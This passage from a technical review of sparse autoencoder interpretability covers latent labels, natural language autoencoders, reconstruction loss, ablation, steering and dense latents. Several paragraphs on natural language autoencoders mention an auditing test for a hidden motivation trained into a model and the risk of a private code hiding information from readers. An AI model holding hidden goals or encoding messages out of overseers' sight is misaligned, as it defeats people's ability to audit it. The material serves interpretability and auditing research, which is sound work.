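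### What activates a latent and what it makes the model say

All of these labels describe the text that activates a latent. A second label can describe how the latent's decoder direction affects the model's output.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* looks for both kinds of meaning without using any text. It compares each encoder row with the vectors for input tokens, and each decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to score output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, many latents in the early layers matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none matched a group of output tokens. In the last layer, over half matched a group of output tokens and hardly any matched input tokens. The shares depend on the researchers' cut-offs, but the pattern across layers was fairly stable when they changed those cut-offs.

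Labels based only on activating text should therefore work worst for latents that mainly affect the output. Paulo and colleagues found one such latent at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model produce words associated with reputation. They found no simple description of the text that activates it, and its detection score was only 0.6. A label based on that text would have to cover every context in which a word about reputation might come next. Across their sample, latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better output labels.

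Two latents with different input labels can also have similar effects. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes two latents in an SAE for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In a set of test prompts, adding either direction raised the model's score for the word "aim" by about the same amount.

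When a latent's input and output labels differ, both may be correct. For example, a latent that fires inside an open bracket and makes a closing bracket more likely can be accurately labeled by either behavior. People need the input label to monitor the model and the output label to steer it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested labels on both tasks and got the best results on each by combining input and output descriptions.

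The difference between the two labels matters more for whether the latent represents a concept. By Ronge and colleagues' strict standard, a latent must fire reliably when the concept is in the input, and changing the latent must change the same concept in the output. The coffee latent at layer 18 meets this standard, but the bracket latent doesn't, because it detects one thing and promotes another. It could still be a useful step in the model's computation, but a single label such as "brackets" wouldn't show this difference. The two labels may also differ because one of them is wrong, as with the coffin latent, where steering helped expose the mistake.

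### Describing an activation without a dictionary

A language model can also label a latent without reading any passages. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a latent's decoder direction into a model's activations and train the model's later layers to write a label for the latent. The trained model can label latents it was not trained on, including ones from other SAEs.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use English text instead of latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the language model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single residual-stream activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, learns to reproduce the activation from this text alone. The verbalizer corresponds to an SAE's encoder and the reconstructor to its decoder.

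Before training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in this form. The researchers first train both copies on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that led up to each activation. At this stage, the reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's writing drifts from its original style. The finished NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance.

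This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could, for example, develop a private code in which word order carries hidden information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

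They also tested whether another model could use the descriptions alone to answer questions with known answers. Performance improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions about Claude Opus 4.6's activations, accuracy was already 83% after the training on summaries and then rose to 86%.

In a more practical test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They had latents for some of the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the motivation behind them.

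NLAs avoid several problems with labelling latents. An NLA's description only has to fit one activation, so it doesn't need to cover every context in which a latent fires. It can also mention a concept that has no latent in a dictionary and state how concepts are related, such as who lent a book to whom.

But an NLA's description can still score well without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction only tests whether a description contains enough information to identify the activation. In one of Anthropic's examples, the NLA's description wrongly included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as a source mentioned in a text about Korean historical records. The title is still related to the text's subject, so including it could help the reconstructor. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also describes a case in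 which the reconstruction depended on the wording of a false description.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in their descriptions. For a passage that gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA's descriptions gave three different names, all wrong. Another model could still answer 79% to 86% of classification questions correctly from the descriptions.

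The measure may overstate the error rate because it checks claims only against the text before the activation, so a correct statement about what the model was planning to write could count as unsupported. Still, the invented names are plainly false. In Anthropic's tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues retrained three NLAs, they found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They limited the increase with a different reward, which accounts for the full range of activations that a description could fit.

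Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting broad themes over specific details, especially themes that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Among the claims they could check against the text, broad and recurring ones were more often true. They could not directly check claims about what the model was thinking, which auditors most want. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gets closer to such a check by using facts that a model may infer but is unlikely to state, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English.

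Researchers can test an SAE label on thousands of passages and, if it passes, reuse it whenever the latent fires. This is an advantage over an NLA, which writes a new description for every activation. If its description is accurate for one token, that is only indirect evidence that its description for the next will be.

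## Whether the model computes with the latents

A latent can track a concept accurately and still have no effect on what the model does. Later layers read the residual stream through their own matrices and may not use everything it contains. If nothing in those layers responds to changes along a latent's decoder direction, removing the latent's contribution would leave every prediction unchanged, even if the latent fires on every French sentence and on nothing else.

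To find out whether the model uses a latent, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the output. The table lists the main ways to do this.

| Test | What researchers change | What an effect shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | They swap the activation x for the SAE's reconstruction x̂ | The SAE has lost something the model uses | Which latents matter |
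| Ablation | They subtract one latent's contribution, zᵢdᵢ | That contribution mattered on that input | Whether the latent is a single unit |
| Steering | They add a multiple of dᵢ | Later layers respond to that much of the direction | Whether the model uses it at its ordinary strength |

### What the reconstruction loses

Replacement tests the whole dictionary at once. Researchers run the model on ordinary text with x̂ in place of x at one layer and measure the cross-entropy loss L, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), which tests a new SAE design, reports the damage in two standard forms:

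rise in loss = L(x̂) − L(x)

loss recovered = (L(0) − L(x̂)) / (L(0) − L(x))

Here L(0) is the loss when the activation is set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream removes everything the earlier layers computed, so L(0) is very high, and even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference between L(0) and the model's normal loss. Conmy and Nanda, in *Activation Steering with SAEs*, used an SAE that raised the loss of GPT-2 XL from 2.88 to 3.06 nats, while zeroing the stream raised it above 10. If L(0) is 10, the SAE recovers 97.5% of the difference. But a rise of 0.18 nats means the probability of the correct token typically falls by about a sixth.

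The damage looks even larger when converted into training compute, because language models improve slowly as compute grows. If training with ten times as much compute lowers a model's loss by 0.2 nats, an SAE that raises the loss by 0.2 nats cancels that improvement, although it may still recover 97% of the loss. Gao and colleagues reported that their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but that GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

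The compute figure gives a better sense of scale, but it requires a reliable curve of loss against compute, which is hard to obtain for most models. It also doesn't identify what the SAE lost. A model trained with a tenth of the compute may lack knowledge that GPT-4 with an SAE still has, and vice versa.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an SAE can also make large errors despite high explained variance. In the middle layers of many models, a few enormous values put most of the variance along a single direction, in some models more than 99% of it. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores high on explained variance even if it reconstructs everything else poorly. Outside that direction, their SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance unexplained, depending on the model. The 33% was for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the SAEs explained 99.96%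 of the total variance. When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with the dominant direction removed and added it back afterwards, the damage to the model's predictions fell by up to 44%.

Some of the remaining loss comes from the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not an error affects the output. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that the rise in loss is significantly smaller when a short final stage of training also penalises changes in the model's predictions. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead adapts the language model to the SAE. This improves the fit, but the SAE then describes a slightly changed model.

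### The part that SAEs leave out

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of an SAE's error, x − x̂, is predictable from the activations, so it may not be just random noise that the model ignores. They fitted a linear map from activations to errors on 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, then tested it on another 97,000. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A similar linear predictor explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's size.

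Missing latents would make an SAE's errors partly predictable from its input x. If an SAE has no latents to represent a unit vector w, its error contains (w·x)w, which is a linear function of x. Wider SAEs had less predictable errors, as one would expect if they had learned some of the missing directions.

The unpredictable part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as SAEs got wider at a fixed L0. If that continues, adding latents will never remove it, which fits the floor in Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part reconstructed its target less accurately, and its latents were less interpretable, which suggests that this part contains fewer features that an SAE could learn.

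A weak encoder accounts for little of the unpredictable error. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents and their values, this error fell only slightly. It fell more when they predicted part of it from the outputs of SAEs on earlier components of the model.

Each part of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size. The SAE's errors are about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size. Gurnee reported in 2024 that they damaged predictions more than random changes of the same length, but later studies, which Engels and colleagues cite, found no such difference when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another.

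Any account of the model's computation that uses only latents omits the reconstruction error. Researchers often add this error back when they edit a latent, as Templeton and colleagues did in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment. This keeps the model working normally, but it also passes an unexplained vector to the later layers.

### Removing one latent at a time

Ablation is a more direct test of whether a particular latent matters. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied it to latents that respond to one word and its variants, because the meanings of such latents are hard to dispute. They found these latents by searching for decoder directions that closely matched the model's vector for one token. They subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for predicting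 that token next. For comparison, they removed other latents of similar strength from the same SAE.

In 178 of the 208 layers tested across seven combinations of model and SAE, removing single-token latents lowered the token's score significantly more than removing the other latents did. But the typical effect was small. For nouns other than names, the score dropped by 0.06 on average, which lowers the token's odds against any other token by about 6% if the other token's score stays the same. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which lowers the odds by about 41%. The model could usually do without these latents, so "necessary" is a strong word for most of them.

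The selection method also favours a positive result. Gemma models use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so subtracting a direction that resembles a token's vector tends to lower that token's score. Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing the latents with others that matched a token's vector equally well, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine cases.

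The effects depended on depth. With Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Early deletions disrupted later layers more in total, partly because more layers came after them.

The effects of deleting a latent also depended on the SAE. After each deletion, the researchers translated the stream at the same layer directly into token scores. For 96% to 98% of latents from Llama Scope, a collection of SAEs for Llama models, the token stayed within twice its original rank, so other latents carried much of the same information. On Gemma 2 models, this happened for only 62% to 71% of latents. These figures come from different language models as well as different SAEs, but even on the same model and tokens, BatchTopK latents had larger effects on later layers than Gemma Scope latents did. If every SAE had found the model's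 own unit for a word, removing that unit should have had much the same effect regardless of the SAE.

Ablating a latent can also cause damage that has little to do with what the latent represents. Suppose an activation is 12v, where v is the dominant direction from the variance problem above, and the SAE reconstructs it with two latents, each with a value of 10. Their directions are 0.6v + 0.8u and 0.6v − 0.8u, where u is perpendicular to v. The u terms cancel, so the reconstruction is exactly 12v. Removing the second latent leaves 6v + 8u, so later layers receive a large amount of u that was never in the activation.

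Delisle and Tan found this pattern in real SAEs. They ranked latents by how much removing each one raised the loss. In five models, including GPT-2, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained with a different seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In four of these models, they removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction. This produced 88% to 100% of the loss increase caused by removing the whole latent, which suggests that most of the increase came from broken cancellation.

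The problem is serious for anyone who uses ablation to pick out important latents, but it didn't appear in Gemma 2 models or in SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. When the dominant direction was removed before training, 73% to 99.5% of the most important latents recurred across seeds. This is some evidence that, without the artefact, the latents most important to the model are also among the most reproducible.

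### Reading a latent's role from the weights

Researchers can use the model's weights to predict what each latent does without testing every one on text. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* finds that only about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 models meet its criteria for promoting a coherent group of output tokens.

Other latents may guide attention. An attention block has several heads, each of which computes a query and a key at every position. A head moves information to a position mainly from positions whose keys have a large inner product with that position's query. Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by a head's query or key matrix therefore shows how the latent could influence where that head attends. Some latents strongly favoured a small set of keys, and others attracted attention from many queries.

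The researchers tested both kinds of prediction by ablation. They paired each latent with another that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length.

| Predicted role | How often the predicted latent had the larger effect | Typical size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes a particular token | 88–100% | 0.8–7.1 points of score, compared with 0.02–0.13 |
| Directs where a position attends | 93–100% | 43 to 2,161 times larger |
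| Attracts attention to a position | 88–98% | 9 to 37 times larger |

These differences are large, so the weights do contain information about how later layers respond. But the researchers measured each effect on the text that activated the latent most strongly, where the effect should be close to its largest. They also compared latents with other latents, so the result doesn't show that latents are better units than, for example, directions found by a probe.

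Researchers at Anthropic found in May 2026 that a latent's connections can help explain its role in the model when its label doesn't. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict the outputs of MLP blocks instead of reconstructing the residual stream. Two latents were active when the model was asked for the colour of grass. Both responded to green in computer code and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

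The two latents had different effects because they tended to activate different later latents. The one that changed the answer was connected to latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other was connected to latents for the six-character codes that represent colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for green's code instead, suppressing this second latent changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. So if suppressing a latent doesn't change the answer to one prompt, that is poor evidence that the model never uses it.

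To test this more widely, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. Only one latent in each group changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right one first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
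|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Predictions from the activating text, which most labels describe, were hardly better than guessing. Knowing the connections helped, but predictions remained poor even with all the information. Ten groups is a small sample, and because the researchers had chosen latents that looked alike, ordinary labels may do better on easier cases.

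### Latents for concepts and latents for functions

Some latents may contribute to the model's computation without representing a particular concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish latents tied to fixed information, such as a city's country, from latents that support an operation, such as copying a word, on whatever the prompt supplies.

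They looked for the second kind at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one task, the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to pairs of words. It might show that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find", then give a new list containing both words, which the model should label "find". They selected latents active on at least 90% of a task's examples, across different words and answers. They removed all these latents together at the last token, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in place. The table shows the results for a TopK SAE, using only questions the model normally gets right.

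| Task | Latents removed | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after removing similar latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the label for a pair of words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Complete a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Copy the word that followed an earlier sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word, following examples | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

This is some of the clearest evidence that a model depends on information carried by a few latents at their ordinary strengths. The control latents were active about as often and as strongly, so the drop isn't just what happens when any active latents are deleted. Broken cancellation is also a less likely explanation here than in GPT-2, because Delisle and Tan's ranking problem did not occur in Gemma 2 2B. But the results vary with the SAE. In a ReLU SAE, removing 25 latents left accuracy on the labelling task at 76.5%.

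Hoang and colleagues then removed one latent at a time in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's token scores. If a latent always promoted the same answer, these changes should point in nearly the same direction. They did so for only three of the 239 latents selected for the four tasks. The researchers could not assign a pattern to 159, and most of the rest had scattered effects. A latent that helps the model copy words would have scattered effects, because copying "apple" and copying "car" raise the scores of different tokens.

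Latents for countries had somewhat more orderly effects. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data changed the scores within a few dimensions, but only 25 of more than 10,000 changed them in a single consistent direction. A latent can have a fixed decoder direction and a clear role but no fixed effect on the output, because later layers combine it with everything else in the context. This limits what we can predict from a label, but the latent can still be a genuine part of the computation, just as a step in a computer program can produce a different result each time it runs.

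### Latents that are active much of the time

The latents that McDougall and colleagues removed from Gemma Scope 2 for firing too often are called dense latents. Sun and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B to test whether such latents are just by-products of training. They took the dense latents of an SAE at layer 25, removed those latents' directions from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before.

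If dense latents were just an accident of training, they should have appeared in both cases, so the result suggests that they reflect something in the stream that is active on a large share of tokens. Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's value can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative.

Retraining shows that the stream contains these directions, but not that the model uses them. A pair of dense latents that affects the model's confidence is better evidence of use. These latents lie mostly along directions that have almost no effect on the output of the model's final matrix, so they barely favour one token over another. But they make the activation longer, and the model rescales each activation to a standard size just before applying that matrix. A large component along one of these directions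 therefore shrinks the rest of the activation, which brings the token scores closer together and makes the prediction less certain.

When Sun and colleagues removed the stream's component along the pair, the model became more confident, as this explanation implies. When they repeated the test but held the rescaling at its original level, most of the effect disappeared. Together, these tests go further than most ablations because they identify the step through which the latents act.

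Other dense latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, which is useful at almost every token. At layer 25, about a fifth of the dense latents promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. In the middle layers, some pairs seem to follow whichever topics a text is about. One pair distinguished facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

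Steering with such a pair moved the model's writing towards the topics from the same text. For the most successful pairs, a language model judging the results found the match unclear in only 2% to 5% of cases, compared with 53% to 80% when it saw examples from other texts. The latents may therefore work like the operations that Hoang and colleagues studied, keeping the same role while the content changes.

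Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. They also point out that dense latents could together cover the right part of the stream even if no single latent matches a direction the model uses. Their results are good evidence against treating dense latents as noise and removing them by default, but weaker evidence that each one is a separate feature.

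### What a successful steering experiment proves

Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge latent made Claude claim to be the bridge. Such results show that later layers respond to the latent's direction, and they are often the most persuasive evidence that latents are features. Conmy and Nanda give a simpler example. Earlier researchers had made GPT-2 XL write angrily by adding to the stream its activation on "Anger" minus its activation on "Calm". When Conmy and Nanda examined the activation on "Anger" with an SAE, the most active latent was one for anger. Adding only this latent's direction worked better than adding the whole difference, for the same damage to the model's general predictions.

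However, the angriest set of completions came from setting the latent to just over 30 times its ordinary value. A direction can affect the output at that strength even if it has no effect at its usual strength. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(s − 5), where s is the strength along the latent's direction. If the latent normally contributes 1 to s and nothing else contributes, the neuron outputs 0. At 30 times that strength, the neuron outputs 25 and may change the model's output dramatically.

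Successful steering also doesn't show that a latent is a single unit. If later layers respond separately to u₁ and u₂, adding a latent that points halfway between them produces both effects, which may look like one concept. Directions that nobody regards as the model's units can steer too. Differences between average activations often steer better than SAE latents, and in one setting Korznikov and colleagues' partly frozen SAE edited facts as well as a fully trained one.

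A latent's meaning also doesn't reliably predict how useful it will be for steering. Conmy and Nanda tried to make GPT-2 XL talk about weddings, starting with the difference between its activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Keeping only the latents with clear, relevant meanings produced a much worse steering vector than the original. They built another vector from the ten latents most active at each position in the first sentence. It improved greatly when they also subtracted a few latents that were active only on the second sentence, but they weren't sure why.

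Ablating a latent at its ordinary strength avoids the problem of size, but it can't show whether the model uses the latent as one unit. To find that out, researchers need to test the latent's parts separately, as Chanin and colleagues did with the latent for the word "short". The whole latent passed the ablation test, but the model was using only the first-letter information that the latent had absorbed.
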